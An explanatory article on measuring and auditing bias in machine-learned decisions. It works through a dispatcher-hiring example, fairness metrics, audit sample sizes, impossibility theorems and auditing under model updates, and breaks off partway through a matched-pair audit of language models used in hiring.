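# What audits, training-data curation and model selection can predict about bias in machine-learned decisions

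## Learned decision systems, their errors and the three procedures meant to control them

A learned decision system makes or recommends decisions about people using a rule that a program has fitted to data on past cases. In older automated systems, a person wrote the rule, such as rejecting anyone without a driving licence. Employers now use learned systems to screen job applicants, courts use them to score defendants, and welfare agencies use them to flag claims for investigation. These systems make mistakes, which can affect one sex or race more than another.

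Developers and regulators use three procedures to control these problems. Curation means choosing, removing, balancing or relabelling the training data before training a model. A fairness audit tests a system's decisions for differences between groups of people. Candidate selection means training or collecting several models and choosing one by its test results. People who use these procedures want to predict how a system will treat new applicants, defendants or claimants. A system small enough to follow by hand can show what such a prediction requires.

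### A model built from 400 past employees

Suppose a delivery company wants a model to help it decide which applicants for dispatcher jobs to interview. It has files on 400 dispatchers it hired over the past ten years. Each file holds what the company knew when the person applied (work history, test results, home address) and whether a manager later rated the dispatcher's first year satisfactory. The application details are the model's inputs, and the rating is the outcome it has to predict.

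The simplest kind of model uses a single yes-or-no question. To train it, a program tries every question the inputs allow and keeps the one that best separates the satisfactory dispatchers from the rest. In these files, that question is whether the person had worked for the previous three years without a gap of more than six months. Of the 240 dispatchers with no such gap, 192 (80%) did well, compared with 32 of the 160 (20%) who had one. The model therefore gives new applicants a score of 0.8 if they have no such gap and 0.2 if they do. Real systems combine many more inputs and produce finer scores, but they are trained in much the same way, by adjusting a rule until its predictions fit the past outcomes as closely as possible.

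The company also needs a threshold to turn scores into decisions. It picks 0.5, a number that does not come from the training data. Applicants who score above it get an interview, and those below it get a rejection letter. In a system with finer scores, moving the threshold changes who is selected, and most of the measures defined below change with it.

The textbook *Fairness and Machine Learning* (Barocas, Hardt and Narayanan, 2022) treats this sequence as a loop that runs from the state of society through measurement and the model to action, and then back through feedback. Problems can arise at any stage. For example, a manager's rating is an imperfect measure of good work. The company also gets ratings only for the people it hires, so anyone the model turns away is missing from the next batch of training data. This is called the selective labels problem.

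Nothing in the model refers to sex. But suppose women in the area more often have a gap in their work history, because more of them took time off to look after small children. The gap is then a proxy, a permitted input that carries information about a protected trait. The law defines protected groups by such traits, for instance race or sex. *Fairness in Algorithmic Decision-Making*, the course notes for Stanford's MS&E 125, describes checking the feature list for a forbidden column as the easiest check to do "and the hardest to defend". The notes use a simulation with ZIP codes to explain why deleting the race column is not enough.

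### Two hundred applicants and six measures

Now 200 people apply, 100 women and 100 men. The last two columns of the table show how each applicant would have done in the job, which no real company would know.

| Group | Score | Decision | Applicants | Would do well | Would not |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Women | 0.8 | Interview | 35 | 28 | 7 |
| Women | 0.2 | Reject | 65 | 13 | 52 |
| Men | 0.8 | Interview | 50 | 40 | 10 |
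| Men | 0.2 | Reject | 50 | 10 | 40 |

Whether a system is fair to women depends on the measure of fairness, and researchers have had trouble agreeing on what to call the measures. Mitchell, Potash and colleagues (2018) compiled a catalogue of definitions in *Prediction-Based Decisions and Fairness* because they found "wildly inconsistent terminology and notation". The measures that matter most for hiring, courts and welfare are simple fractions. Here, an applicant is "suitable" if he or she would do well.

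| Measure | How to compute it | Women | Men |
|---|---|---|---|
| Selection rate | interviewed ÷ all applicants | 35/100 = 35% | 50/100 = 50% |
| False positive rate | unsuitable people interviewed ÷ all unsuitable people | 7/59 = 12% | 10/50 = 20% |
| False negative rate | suitable people rejected ÷ all suitable people | 13/41 = 32% | 10/50 = 20% |
| Calibration, score 0.8 | suitable people ÷ all people with that score | 28/35 = 80% | 40/50 = 80% |
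| Calibration, score 0.2 | suitable people ÷ all people with that score | 13/65 = 20% | 10/50 = 20% |

The demographic parity gap is the difference between the two groups' selection rates, here 15 percentage points. The impact ratio is one group's selection rate divided by that of the most selected group, here 35/50, or 0.70.

The model is perfectly calibrated, so a score of 0.8 means an 80% chance of success for both women and men. It is also right about 80 of the 100 women and 80 of the 100 men. Yet it rejects 32% of suitable women and 20% of suitable men, and women get seven interviews for every ten that men get. A company lawyer could defend the model with true figures from this table, and a rejected applicant could use others to challenge it. The Coleridge Initiative's textbook chapter, *Bias and Fairness*, recommends choosing the social or policy goal first and then the statistical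 property that matches it. If the goal is for suitable people to get interviews, the relevant measure is the false negative rate, which is the share of suitable applicants the model rejects.

The measures also require different data. Anyone who knows the applicants' sex and the decisions can compute the impact ratio. Computing the false negative rate requires the "would do well" entries for the 115 people the company rejected, and selective labels leave those entries blank.

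The impact ratio is widely used because of American employment law. The US Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC) enforces the federal ban on job discrimination, and its Uniform Guidelines on Employee Selection Procedures date from 1978. Under the guidelines' four-fifths rule, a selection rate below four-fifths of the highest group's rate generally counts as evidence of adverse impact (EEOC, 2024). A smaller difference may still count if it is statistically and practically significant. The guidelines also allow that a larger difference may not count if it is based on small numbers and is not statistically significant, or if special recruiting has made the pool of applicants atypical.

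Under a stricter reading, which is easier to apply consistently, an impact ratio below 0.8 counts as adverse impact only if it is also statistically significant. The dispatcher model meets both conditions. If women and men had the same underlying chance of an interview, the probability of a gap of 15 points or more among 200 applicants would be about 3% by a standard test, below the customary cut-off of 5%. With 20 women and 20 men and the same selection rates, the ratio would still be 0.70, but the probability would be about one in three, so the result would not count as adverse impact.

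The rule's legal standing has become uncertain. On June 9, 2026, the Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel concluded that the Guidelines are unlawful and unconstitutional, and the federal personnel office, OPM, then removed references to them from its own hiring regulations. The EEOC has sent the White House a proposal to rescind the Guidelines for review, according to Law360's *EEOC Poised To Withdraw Disparate Impact Guidance*. The ratio remains usable as a calculation whatever happens to the rule.

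All these measures describe statistical properties of algorithms, and *What If Algorithmic Fairness Is a Category Error?* (Narayanan, 2025) argues that such properties have "at best a nebulous relationship" with what happens to people. In the dispatcher case, equal interview rates would do women little good if the managers who interviewed them then hired only men.

### A disparity, an arbitrary decision and an error nobody foresaw

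The 0.70 ratio is a group disparity. Learned systems can also fail in ways that no comparison of women with men would reveal.

It turns out that the training program's winning question was a tie. Asking whether the person scored above 60 on the company's map-reading test sorts past dispatchers exactly as well, getting 320 of the 400 right. The program kept the question about work history because that column came first in the file. Now take an applicant with a nine-month gap and a map-reading score of 74. She gets a rejection letter, and with the columns in a different order she would have had an interview. Hers is an arbitrary decision, meaning one that an equally accurate model would have reversed. (Researchers call the existence of many equally accurate models that disagree about individuals "model multiplicity".)

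Whether this wrongs her is disputed. Creel and Hellman argue in *The Algorithmic Leviathan* (2021) that arbitrariness is a moral concern only in special circumstances, such as when many decision-makers use the same algorithm, or different algorithms based on the same data. She can apply elsewhere if one company rejects her arbitrarily, but if every delivery company in the city buys the same model, she faces systemic rejection, meaning that every employer she applies to turns her down.

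Other errors are missed because nobody thought to look for them. Suppose the software that reads application forms skips jobs listed by year alone, such as "2021–2024", so the applicant appears to have spent three years out of work. People who have held one steady job since leaving school, and list it this way, get a score of 0.2. The company doesn't notice the error because no one there sorts applicants by how they write dates.

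Each of these failures can occur without the others. If both questions let through 42 women and 42 men, but not the same people, the impact ratio would be 1, and the woman with the nine-month gap would still be rejected because of the order of the columns. If no other question performed nearly as well as the one about work history, no decision would be arbitrary in this sense, and the ratio would stay at 0.70. The date error affects women and men alike, so it does not change the group comparison. Every model that uses work history uses the same faulty dates, so replacing one such model with another does not reverse any decisions.

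Another complaint, independent of these errors, is that a company should not be sorting people this way at all. *When is automated decision making legitimate?*, a chapter of the textbook by Barocas and colleagues, separates that question of legitimacy from how groups are treated relative to one another.

### Who curates, who selects and who audits

Curation comes first, and whoever holds the data does it, either the company or the vendor that sells it the model. For the dispatcher model, a data team might delete the work-history field, add files on women until both sexes are equally represented, or correct the ratings of a manager who marked women down. The team needs the full records to do this, and for the last two changes it also needs to know each person's sex, which many companies do not record.

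Model selection follows training. The developer builds perhaps twenty models, tests each on cases held back from training, and keeps one. A company comparing products from several vendors does the same with less information. Both need test cases with known outcomes and group membership. Under long-standing American guidance from the EEOC, an employer choosing between two "substantially equally valid" selection procedures should use the one with the lesser adverse impact. If the map-reading question let in more women than an equally valid alternative, that would be a reason to choose it.

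Audits can take place before a system's release, after it, or both. In *AI Auditing and the Access Question*, Cen and Alur distinguish between internal auditors, who work for the organization, external auditors, whom the organization hires, and third parties such as regulators, whom it does not hire. A retrospective audit examines decisions already made, while a prospective audit tests the system before release or on situations that have not come up yet.

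An auditor's access matters at least as much as the audit's timing. The auditor might see the training data, the training procedure, the untrained model's design or the trained model. Cen and Alur favor the trained model because the same data can yield many models that differ in accuracy and fairness, so inspecting the data often cannot show how a particular model behaves. With black-box access, the auditor chooses the inputs and sees the outputs but not the model's workings. Cen and Alur think this is often enough, much as a crash test requires no engineering drawings. It also suits companies that want to protect trade secrets. Critics they cite reply that an auditor with only this access cannot study a system's parts separately or suggest a remedy.

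A common use of black-box access is the matched-pair test, in which the auditor submits two cases that differ only in a protected trait or a signal of it, such as the first name. This test would detect no bias in the dispatcher model, which gives Emily and Greg identical scores when their work histories are identical. The impact ratio is still 0.70, because the disparity comes from the proxy, which the matched pair holds fixed.

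### What a guarantee would have to say

A guarantee is a statement about decisions the system has yet to make, whereas "Our model passed its audit" is about past ones. For the dispatcher model, a guarantee might be that interview rates for women and men applying to the city depot will differ by at most 10 percentage points until the company next retrains the model or the year ends, and that the method behind this promise errs no more than one time in twenty. If any of these parts were missing, the promise would be hard to check.

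The confidence part is where the numbers bite. Cen and Alur write a requirement of this kind as

g(f) = |selection rate of group 1 − selection rate of group 2| − η

where f is the model and η is the permitted gap, and they call the model compliant if g(f) is zero or less. The rates in the formula are those for the whole population of possible applicants, which nobody observes. The auditor has 200 people. Among them the gap is 15 points, but with so few cases the 95% confidence interval runs from about 1.5 to 28.5 points. The true gap could easily be 8, within the promise, or 20, far outside it.

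On the same evidence, the company passes if the auditor presumes compliance until the evidence refutes it, and fails if the auditor presumes non-compliance until the company shows otherwise. Cen and Alur compare this choice to the legal burden of proof. They also point out that an audit has error rates of its own, namely how often it would condemn a compliant model and how often it would catch one that breaks the rule. If an audit report gives neither figure, readers can't tell how strongly a pass indicates compliance.

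Cen and Alur describe black-box results as faithful to how the system would behave in practice. That is right for the version and inputs the auditor tried, but it does not carry over to different applicants. If the company opens a depot in a resort town where most people work seasonally, a gap in someone's work history no longer means what it meant in the city. This is distribution shift, a difference between the cases used to test a model and those it handles in use. A promise about women and men also leaves open how the model treats women over 50, and an auditor with only eight of them in the sample cannot say much about that. The period a claim covers also matters, because every retraining produces a new model. New York City's Local Law 144 calls for an audit of hiring tools before first use and every year after, and Canada's directive on automated decisions calls for reassessment after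 major changes.

A guarantee from curation would have to be broader still, covering every model that a developer might reasonably train on the curated data, unless it named the training method and held only for that method. A guarantee from candidate selection has to account for chance. Suppose twenty models each have a true gap of 10 points, and the developer tests each on a fresh set of 200 applicants. The sampling error is about 7 points per test, so at least one model will probably show no gap, and the developer will be tempted to pick it.

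### The human version, and the kinds of evidence

Before the delivery company bought a model, it used recruiters, and it had rough equivalents of all three procedures for them. It trained them, could review their past decisions, and chose whom to appoint. A promise about a recruiter's future decisions needs the same parts as a promise about a model's, but the evidence is harder to collect. Cen and Alur observe that to run a black-box audit on human hiring, an auditor would have to gather everyone involved, hand them a stack of applications and watch. That takes a lot of time, and people can behave differently when they know they are being watched.

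Four kinds of evidence help show how well these procedures work, for models or for people. A mathematical proof covers every case that fits its assumptions, including untested ones, but it cannot establish that a particular company's applicants fit them. In a controlled experiment, researchers can change one thing, such as the share of women in the training data, hold the rest fixed and attribute any difference in the results to that change. Strictly, the finding applies only to the datasets and models they used. Records from deployed systems cover real applicants and rejections, but selective labels and company secrecy limit what anyone can compute from them. Legal texts determine what an employer, a court or an agency owes the people it makes decisions about, and therefore which figures in the dispatcher table anyone has a duty to produce, but they contain no measurements themselves.

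## What mathematics shows about testing for bias

An auditor sees some of a system's decisions and wants to draw conclusions about the rest. Arithmetic limits what the auditor can conclude from a sample, and the limits are the same whether a model or a recruiter made the decisions.

### How many people an audit needs

Suppose that in the long run a model interviews 50% of the men who apply and 40% of the women. The impact ratio is 40/50, or 0.8, which is exactly the threshold of the four-fifths rule. An auditor checks the model's decisions on 100 men and 100 women.

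In a random sample of n people, the selection rate has a variance of p(1 − p)/n, where p is the true rate. The variances of independent samples add up, so the standard error of the gap between the groups (its typical sampling error) is

√(0.5 × 0.5/100 + 0.4 × 0.6/100) = √0.0049 = 0.07

or 7 percentage points. About 95% of samples show a gap within 1.96 standard errors of the true one, which here means 14 points either way. If the auditor happens to observe a gap of exactly 10 points, the 95% confidence interval runs from −4 to 24 points. Those data fit a model that treats the sexes alike, and they also fit one with twice the real gap. The ratio is no steadier. Because its true value sits on the line, about half of all such samples will put it below 0.8.

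Also requiring statistical significance removes many false alarms but causes audits to miss more real gaps. *Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring* (2026) applies both conditions to hiring data and treats a gap as significant when it is at least 1.96 times its standard error. With 100 people per group, the observed gap has to be about 14 points to meet that threshold. If a model's true gap is 10 points, an audit of that size would find a significant gap only about 30% of the time.

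A larger sample shrinks the standard error. For an 80% chance of detection (statisticians call this 80% power), the true gap must equal 2.8 standard errors: 1.96 to reach the cut-off, plus 0.84 so that four samples in five clear it. With n people in each group,

0.10 = 2.8 × √(0.49/n), so n = 2.8² × 0.49/0.10² ≈ 384.

In *Measures of classification bias derived from sample size analysis*, Ivrissimtzis, Concannon and colleagues (2026) use a slightly different approximation from the statistical literature, which gives 387. They propose using the required sample size as a measure of bias in its own right, since smaller differences take more cases to detect. In their face-recognition data, two systems each had a gap of 0.33 percentage points between Black women and Black men. Detecting it would take about 88,600 cases for the system that was right about 94% of the time, but about 33,300 for the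 one right about 98% of the time, because rates close to 100% vary less from sample to sample.

Auditing for bias against a small group requires a larger pool of applications. If women make up 2% of applicants, an auditor who wants 384 of them has to wait for 384/0.02 = 19,200 applications. That target is safe but larger than necessary. A pool that size also includes 18,816 men, so the auditor knows the men's rate almost exactly, and nearly all the uncertainty comes from the women's rate. Redoing the calculation with unequal groups gives 192 women, or about 9,600 applicants, though a small employer may never receive even that many.

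Pooling jobs gives a larger sample but can hide disparities within each job. *Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring* argues that when a vendor's algorithm serves many employers, each position needs its own analysis. Suppose 100 women and 100 men apply for each of two jobs. For one job the model selects 30 women and 50 men, and for the other it selects 50 women and 30 men. The pooled impact ratio is 1, although each job on its own has a ratio of 0.6.

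Measures that compare whole rankings can need even more data. One of them, ABROCA, summarizes how differently a model separates good from bad cases in two groups. *Toward Sufficient Statistical Power in Algorithmic Bias Assessment* (2025) reports that 500 people per group gave an 80% chance of detecting a difference only when the groups' AUCs differed by at least 0.1. (AUC is the chance that the model ranks a random good case above a random bad one.) The chance of detection fell further when one group or one outcome was much rarer than the other.

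An audit can fail to find a gap without showing that the gap is small. To show that it is small, the auditor assumes a gap of at least 10 points and rejects that assumption only if the whole confidence interval lies between −10 and 10. By convention this is a 90% interval, which lets a model with a 10-point gap pass at most about 5% of the time. For an 80% chance of passing, a model that selects 50% of both groups would need an audit of about 430 people per group, and one that selects 50% of one group and 45% of the other would need about 1,230 per group. Companies therefore have to pay for larger audits when they must prove compliance than when regulators must prove a violation.

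### When the auditor finds no errors

Suppose the auditor checks how the company's software reads application forms, goes through n of them by hand and finds no mistakes. If the true error rate is u, the chance of n clean forms in a row is (1 − u)ⁿ. The highest error rate the auditor can't rule out at 95% confidence is the one that makes this chance 5%:

(1 − u)ⁿ = 0.05, so u = 1 − 0.05^(1/n).

This is the exact bound that *Statistical design considerations for pilot studies transitioning therapies* gives for small medical trials in which no patient suffers a particular side effect. Taking logarithms turns it into something one can do in one's head. The natural logarithm of 0.05 is almost exactly −3, and for small u the logarithm of 1 − u is close to −u, so nu ≈ 3 and

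u ≈ 3/n.

By the rule of three, the error rate could still be 1% after 300 forms with no errors. A company that wants to promise fewer than one error in a thousand needs about 3,000 forms with no errors.

Drug-safety monitors use the same rule, and *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals*, a guide to their methods, notes that it also applies within subgroups. The dispatcher audit had only eight women over 50. If the model made no errors on them, the exact formula still allows an error rate as high as 31%. According to the guide, the rule can also make an unseen event look more common than it is. This is because 3/n is a ceiling, and the true rate may be far below it.

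The rule assumes that the auditor draws cases at random from the population that matters and recognizes any error on seeing it. Both assumptions are doubtful for the date-reading fault in the dispatcher model. If one applicant in 500 lists jobs by year alone, a random sample of 300 has a 55% chance of containing none of them. Even if the sample does contain one, an auditor who looks only at the scores will see an ordinary rejection.

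### Groups within groups

A model can pass a bias test for each sex and each race and still fail completely for a combination of the two. In *Preventing Fairness Gerrymandering*, Kearns, Neel and colleagues (2017) imagine a population split evenly by sex and by race (Black or white), and a classifier that accepts only Black men and white women. It accepts half of each sex and half of each race, but no Black women.

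Auditors can test combinations of traits for bias, but the number of groups grows quickly. Two sexes, five racial categories, four age bands and a yes-or-no disability field make 2 × 5 × 4 × 2 = 80 groups. If 10,000 applicants were spread evenly, each group would have 125 people, but real applicants aren't spread evenly, so some groups would have fewer. Eighteen yes-or-no traits make 2¹⁸ = 262,144 groups.

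Running many tests also produces false alarms. At the usual 5% level, 80 tests of a model that treats all groups equally will flag four groups on average. An auditor can prevent most of these false alarms by dividing the 5% by the number of tests, which raises the cut-off for z from 1.96 to 3.42. The number of people needed per group then rises from the 384 in the earlier calculation to about 890.

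In a very small group, no result can be statistically significant. If a model rejects 90% of everyone, a group of 20 with no acceptances is unremarkable, because that would happen by chance about 12% of the time (0.9²⁰). *Size-adaptive Hypothesis Testing for Fairness* (Ferrara, Cozzi and colleagues, 2025) puts the minimum for a significant result at 35 people, all of them rejected. If the model rejects half of everyone, a group of ten needs at least nine rejections to reach significance. The paper's procedure uses the ordinary confidence interval when there are at least 30 acceptances and 30 rejections both inside and outside the group. Otherwise, it starts from a neutral assumption about the two rates, updates it with the counts, simulates thousands of possible gaps between them and reports the range that holds 95% of those gaps.

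*Overcoming the Resolution Limit* (2026) turns such intervals into a score, the "significant excess", which is the distance from zero to the nearer end of the interval, or zero if the interval includes zero. In the example of 50% and 40% selection rates, with 100 people per group, the interval is 10 ± 14 points and the excess is zero. With 384 per group, the interval is 10 ± 7 points and the excess is 3 points, though the model is the same. A score of zero may therefore reflect a fair model or a small sample, and ranking two models by this score is misleading unless their samples are similar in size.

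Kearns and colleagues give small groups less weight. They multiply each group's share of the population by the distance between its selection rate and the overall rate, and require the product to stay below a limit. In their example, Black women are a quarter of the population and their selection rate is 50 percentage points below the overall rate, which gives 0.25 × 0.5 = 0.125. A group that makes up 2% of the population and falls 40 points below the overall rate gets only 0.008, so it would pass a limit of 0.01. Ferrara and colleagues cite the objection that this may leave small groups unprotected even when a model treats them very badly. The advantage of the weighting is that a single dataset can give good estimates of the weighted gaps for a huge number of groups. With d yes-or-no traits, the number of cases needed grows roughly in proportion to d, although the number of groups grows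 as 2ᵈ.

The hard part is finding the worst group in such a family. A computer can check 262,144 groups one at a time, but each added trait doubles the number of groups, and 60 traits make more than a billion billion. Kearns and colleagues asked whether a cleverer search could avoid checking every group, and they answered by relating the search to agnostic learning, an old problem in learning theory. In agnostic learning, a program looks for the rule in a given family that best predicts a set of labels, with no assurance that any rule predicts them well.

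Auditing can be treated as a learning problem in which people's protected traits are the inputs and the model's decisions are the labels. If a group has an unusual selection rate, membership in it helps predict the decisions. In the example above, guessing "accepted" for Black men and "rejected" for everyone else is right 75% of the time, while guessing from sex alone is no better than chance. Conversely, a rule that predicts the decisions better than chance picks out a group with an unusual selection rate. An auditing program that always found violations quickly could therefore solve the learning problem quickly. Under standard assumptions in complexity theory, no program can do that, even for groups as simple as "female and over 50 and disabled".

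This worst-case result shows that there are populations on which every fast method fails, but a given applicant pool may not be one of them. Kearns and colleagues themselves used ordinary regression to search for violations in a crime dataset with 18 protected attributes, and it worked well enough to train a fairer classifier. However, hard cases can occur even when traits follow a bell curve. *Near-Optimal Cryptographic Hardness of Learning With Homogeneous Halfspaces Under Gaussian Marginals* (2026) extends the hardness proofs to such traits, with groups defined by whether a weighted sum of the traits is above zero.

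An auditor who finds a group that a model seems to mistreat can check the finding on fresh data, but a search that finds no such group may have missed one. An auditor also cannot require fairness to every conceivable group, because the people a model gets wrong form a group for which its error rate is 100%.

If auditors fix the list of groups in advance, they can bound the gap for each group with enough members at a stated confidence level, after correcting for the number of groups. Auditors who are allowed to choose their test cases sometimes need fewer. *Efficient Active Auditing of Multi-Group Fairness with Bias Probes* (Ajarra and Basu, 2026) derives upper and lower bounds on the number of queries needed to estimate the largest gap among several groups without reconstructing the model.

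### Measures that cannot all be equal

Passing one fairness test can force a system to fail another, even if the auditor knows every decision and every outcome.

The best-known case is COMPAS, a score that American courts have used to estimate whether a defendant will be arrested again. In 2016 the news organization ProPublica analyzed scores from Broward County, Florida, and found that among defendants who did not reoffend, Black defendants were nearly twice as likely as white defendants to have a high-risk rating. Northpointe, the company behind COMPAS, replied that a high-risk rating was equally reliable for both groups. Both findings were correct, and *Fair prediction with disparate impact* (Chouldechova, 2017) explained how they could both be true.

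In this setting a "positive" is someone the score flags as high risk, so a false positive is a harm (in the dispatcher example it was an undeserved interview). Take a group of N people, of whom a share p will reoffend. This share is the group's base rate. The score misses a fraction FNR of the reoffenders, the false negative rate, and correctly flags the other Np(1 − FNR). Precision, or PPV, is the share of flagged people who do reoffend, so for every correct flag there are (1 − PPV)/PPV wrong ones. Multiplying the two gives the number of false positives. Dividing that by the N(1 − p) people who will not reoffend gives the false positive rate:

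FPR = p/(1 − p) × (1 − PPV)/PPV × (1 − FNR)

Suppose two groups have reoffending rates of 50% and 30%, and a score has 60% precision and misses 40% of reoffenders in each group.

| Per 1,000 people | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Will reoffend | 500 | 300 |
| Correctly flagged | 300 | 180 |
| Flagged in total | 500 | 300 |
| Wrongly flagged | 200 | 120 |
| Will not reoffend | 500 | 700 |
| False positive rate | 40% | 17% |

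The difference between group A's false positive rate of 40% and group B's 17% can arise without anyone intending it. The developer can shift the disparity to another measure but can't remove it. To bring group A's false positive rate down to 17% at the same precision, the score would have to miss 74% of group A's reoffenders. If both groups had a false positive rate of 17% and a false negative rate of 40%, a flag would be right 78% of the time in group A and 60% of the time in group B.

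In the Broward County data, the base rates were 51% for Black defendants and 39% for white defendants. If precision and miss rates were equal for both groups, the equation would give Black defendants a false positive rate 1.6 times as high as that of white defendants. COMPAS missed a smaller share of Black reoffenders, which raises the ratio further. The same equation explains why the dispatcher model's false positive rates differ between the sexes even though its precision is the same for both.

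Chouldechova's equation applies once someone has set a threshold. Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2016), in *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores*, proved a related theorem about the scores themselves. They considered three conditions:

- Within each group, the scores are calibrated, so a score of 0.3 means a 30% chance.
- People who turn out to be positives have the same average score in both groups.
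- People who turn out to be negatives have the same average score in both groups.

The reason these conflict takes only a few lines. If the scores are calibrated, the average score in a group equals its base rate p. Call the average score y among the positives and x among the negatives. Then py + (1 − p)x = p, which rearranges to

(1 − p)x = p(1 − y).

If x and y are the same in both groups, then unless both sides of this equation are zero, it fixes the ratio p/(1 − p), and the groups must have the same base rate. Both sides are zero when x = 0 and y = 1. In that case, every positive has a score of 1 and every negative a score of 0, which is perfect prediction. Therefore, no set of scores meets all three conditions unless the base rates are equal or prediction is perfect. Kleinberg and colleagues also proved that scores can approximately satisfy the conditions only if the base rates are approximately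 equal or prediction is approximately perfect.

The proof holds however the scores are produced. A panel of judges who wrote down probabilities would face the same conflict, so replacing the model with people doesn't avoid it. Letting a model decide only some of the cases doesn't avoid it either. *What Should We Do when Our Ideas of Fairness Conflict?*, a survey of responses to these theorems, describes classifiers that satisfy all the conditions on a chosen subset of people and pass everyone else to a human. The conflict reappears when the decisions of the classifier and the human are taken together.

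Another response is that a decision doesn't have to meet every condition at once, because its purpose can determine which one matters. Chouldechova worked through the case in which a high-risk rating brings a harsher penalty. If the rating adds a year in jail, false positive rates of 40% in group A and 17% in group B mean that people who would not have reoffended serve an average of 2.7 months more in group A. If the rating instead brings an offer of support, a false positive does little harm, and the main concern is the people the score missed.

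Philosophers and lawyers disagree about which measure should take priority in general. Hedden, whose argument the survey summarizes, holds that calibration is the only one of these measures that bears on fairness, since error rates can differ even when a predictor makes the best possible use of the evidence and ignores group membership. Hellman answers that fairness concerns what to do, while calibration concerns what to believe. She would compare the ratio of false positives to false negatives across groups, because it indicates how a decision-maker weighs the two kinds of mistake. In the table above, that ratio is 1 in both groups (200 to 200, and 120 to 120). On her measure, the decision-maker weighs the errors alike in both groups, even though someone who will not reoffend is more than twice as likely to be flagged in group A.

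The purpose argument is a good reply to the claim that the theorems prove every score unfair. It works less well when one score has several uses, or when the person judged and the agency judging them want different things from it. In any case, almost every system would fail an audit that required all these forms of equality, so anyone writing a usable audit rule has to choose some of them and explain why.

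### Outcomes nobody observed

Calculating the error rates in these equations requires everyone's outcomes. When labels are selective, the rejected applicants' outcomes are missing, and a larger sample doesn't supply them.

The dispatcher model shows how wide the range of possible false negative rates can be. It selects 35 of 100 women. Suppose the company hires all 35 and 28 do well. If x of the 65 rejected women would also have done well, the false negative rate is x/(28 + x). Since x could be anything from 0 to 65, the rate could be anything from 0 to 70%. For men, with 40 successful hires and 50 rejections, the range is 0 to 56%. The company can, however, compute precision, which is 80% for both sexes.

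Narrowing those ranges requires an assumption or an experiment. The most common assumption is that rejected people would have done as well as accepted people with the same recorded details. In the company's old files, 20% of the dispatchers with a gap in their work history did well. Applying that rate to the new rejections gives the false negative rates in the earlier table, 32% for women and 20% for men. But recruiters met those earlier dispatchers in person before hiring them. If they hired people with gaps only when something else impressed them, 20% is too high for the people the model now rejects. This method also requires data on some accepted people with each set of recorded details. Once the model rejects everyone with a gap, the company collects no new evidence about how such people perform.

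An auditor who doubts the 20% can try a range of values. If between 10% and 30% of the rejected applicants would have done well, the false negative rate is between 19% and 41% for women and between 11% and 27% for men. These ranges overlap, so the auditor can't tell which sex the model treats worse without also assuming that the percentage is the same for both.

When courts assign cases to judges more or less at random, researchers have another way to help fill in the missing outcomes. A lenient judge releases some defendants whom a strict judge would have detained, and researchers can use those defendants' later records. This works only if the judges get similar defendants and would rank them by risk in roughly the same order. It also can't supply outcomes for defendants whom even the most lenient judge detains.

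The most direct remedy is to accept a few rejected people at random. If the company hired 20 of them and four did well, the 95% interval for their success rate would run from about 6% to 44%, which is wide but requires no guess about who they are. An employer can often do this, but a court that did the same would be releasing defendants it considers dangerous.

### When the model changes after the audit

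Companies update their models when, for example, they get new data or the market changes. Ajarra and Basu (2026), in *Auditing Fairness under Model Updates*, asked when an audit of the current version can also cover later ones. In their framework, the owner gives the auditor a random sample of cases with the current model's decisions and declares the class of models from which the next version will come, such as all decision trees up to a certain size. The auditor estimates the current demographic parity gap and looks for models in the declared class that would preserve it.

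They define two levels of success. A class of models is weakly auditable if, with enough cases, the auditor can reliably find one model in it whose gap matches the present one as closely as the class allows, within any chosen tolerance. It is strongly auditable if the auditor can find every model that preserves the gap. Every finite class is auditable in both senses. Their bound on the number of cases for weak auditing grows only with the logarithm of the number of models, so at 95% confidence it is about twice as large for a class of a thousand models as for a class of two.

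Infinite classes, such as all straight lines through a chart of two inputs, need a measure of flexibility. The standard one is the VC dimension, the largest number of cases that the models can label in every possible way. Straight lines can do this for three points but never for four, so their VC dimension is 3. An auditor of the parity gap needs less detail, because accepting one of two women has the same effect on the gap whichever woman it is. Ajarra and Basu therefore define an "SP dimension" (for statistical parity, another name for demographic parity), which counts only patterns that differ in how they treat the groups. With straight lines and three people, two from one group and one from the other, the eight possible labelings reduce to five such patterns.

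Ajarra and Basu's main theorem is that a class of models is weakly auditable exactly when its SP dimension is finite. The number of cases an auditor needs grows at least in proportion to that dimension and quadruples when the tolerance is halved. Classes with infinite VC dimension are not auditable in either sense. According to Ajarra and Basu, any model with a fixed number of adjustable parameters has a finite VC dimension in practice, so this negative result applies to idealized cases such as infinitely wide neural networks, while the obstacle for real systems is the number of cases needed. In tests on COMPAS data and on student records, they replaced a simple logistic regression with a neural network or a random forest. With 1,000 labeled cases, their estimates of the parity gap were off by about 2.3 and 0.8 percentage points respectively.

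An update can still widen the gap, because an auditable class can contain models that discriminate far more than the current one. The theorems concern whether an auditor can identify safe replacements, and the owner still has to choose one. They also cover only the parity gap in the population the auditor sampled, so an update that preserves that gap could raise one group's false negative rate or fail at the resort-town depot.

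Model flexibility is a practical problem for auditors when the owner can switch to any model that agrees with the decisions already audited. *Under manipulations, are some AI models harder to audit?* (Godinot, Le Merrer and colleagues, 2024) proves that when models are flexible enough to fit any labels, no method of choosing queries beats random sampling at bounding what a later version may do.

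## Experiments that test the audits themselves

A larger sample reduces sampling error, but not the error that comes from the choice of test. That choice matters especially for large language models, which are programs that are trained on huge amounts of text and respond to written instructions, called prompts. Employers use these models to screen résumés. An auditor of such a model has to choose the prompt, the résumés and the question. In 2025 and 2026, several research groups varied those choices to see whether the audit's result stayed the same.

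### One résumé, two names

The usual audit of a language model in hiring is a matched-pair test. Gao, Jiang and Yan (2026), in *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?*, ran one on 14 models in four steps:

1. They drew about 6,000 real entry-level job postings in the United States.
2. For each posting they wrote four pairs of candidates. Both candidates in a pair had the same education, work history, age and sex, but one had a distinctively Black name and the other a distinctively White one. This made 24,024 pairs.
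3. They sent the model one candidate at a time, told it to act as a hiring manager and asked for a "yes" or "no" to a phone interview. They set the model to return its most likely answer instead of a random draw.
4. They counted the pairs in which the two answers differed.

GPT-3.5, an OpenAI model from 2023, gave both candidates the same answer in 94% of pairs. In 953 pairs only the White name got a yes, and in 443 only the Black name did. The gap is therefore (953 − 443)/24,024, or 2.12 percentage points. McNemar's test checks whether a fair coin could plausibly have produced such a split:

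(|953 − 443| − 1)² / (953 + 443) ≈ 186

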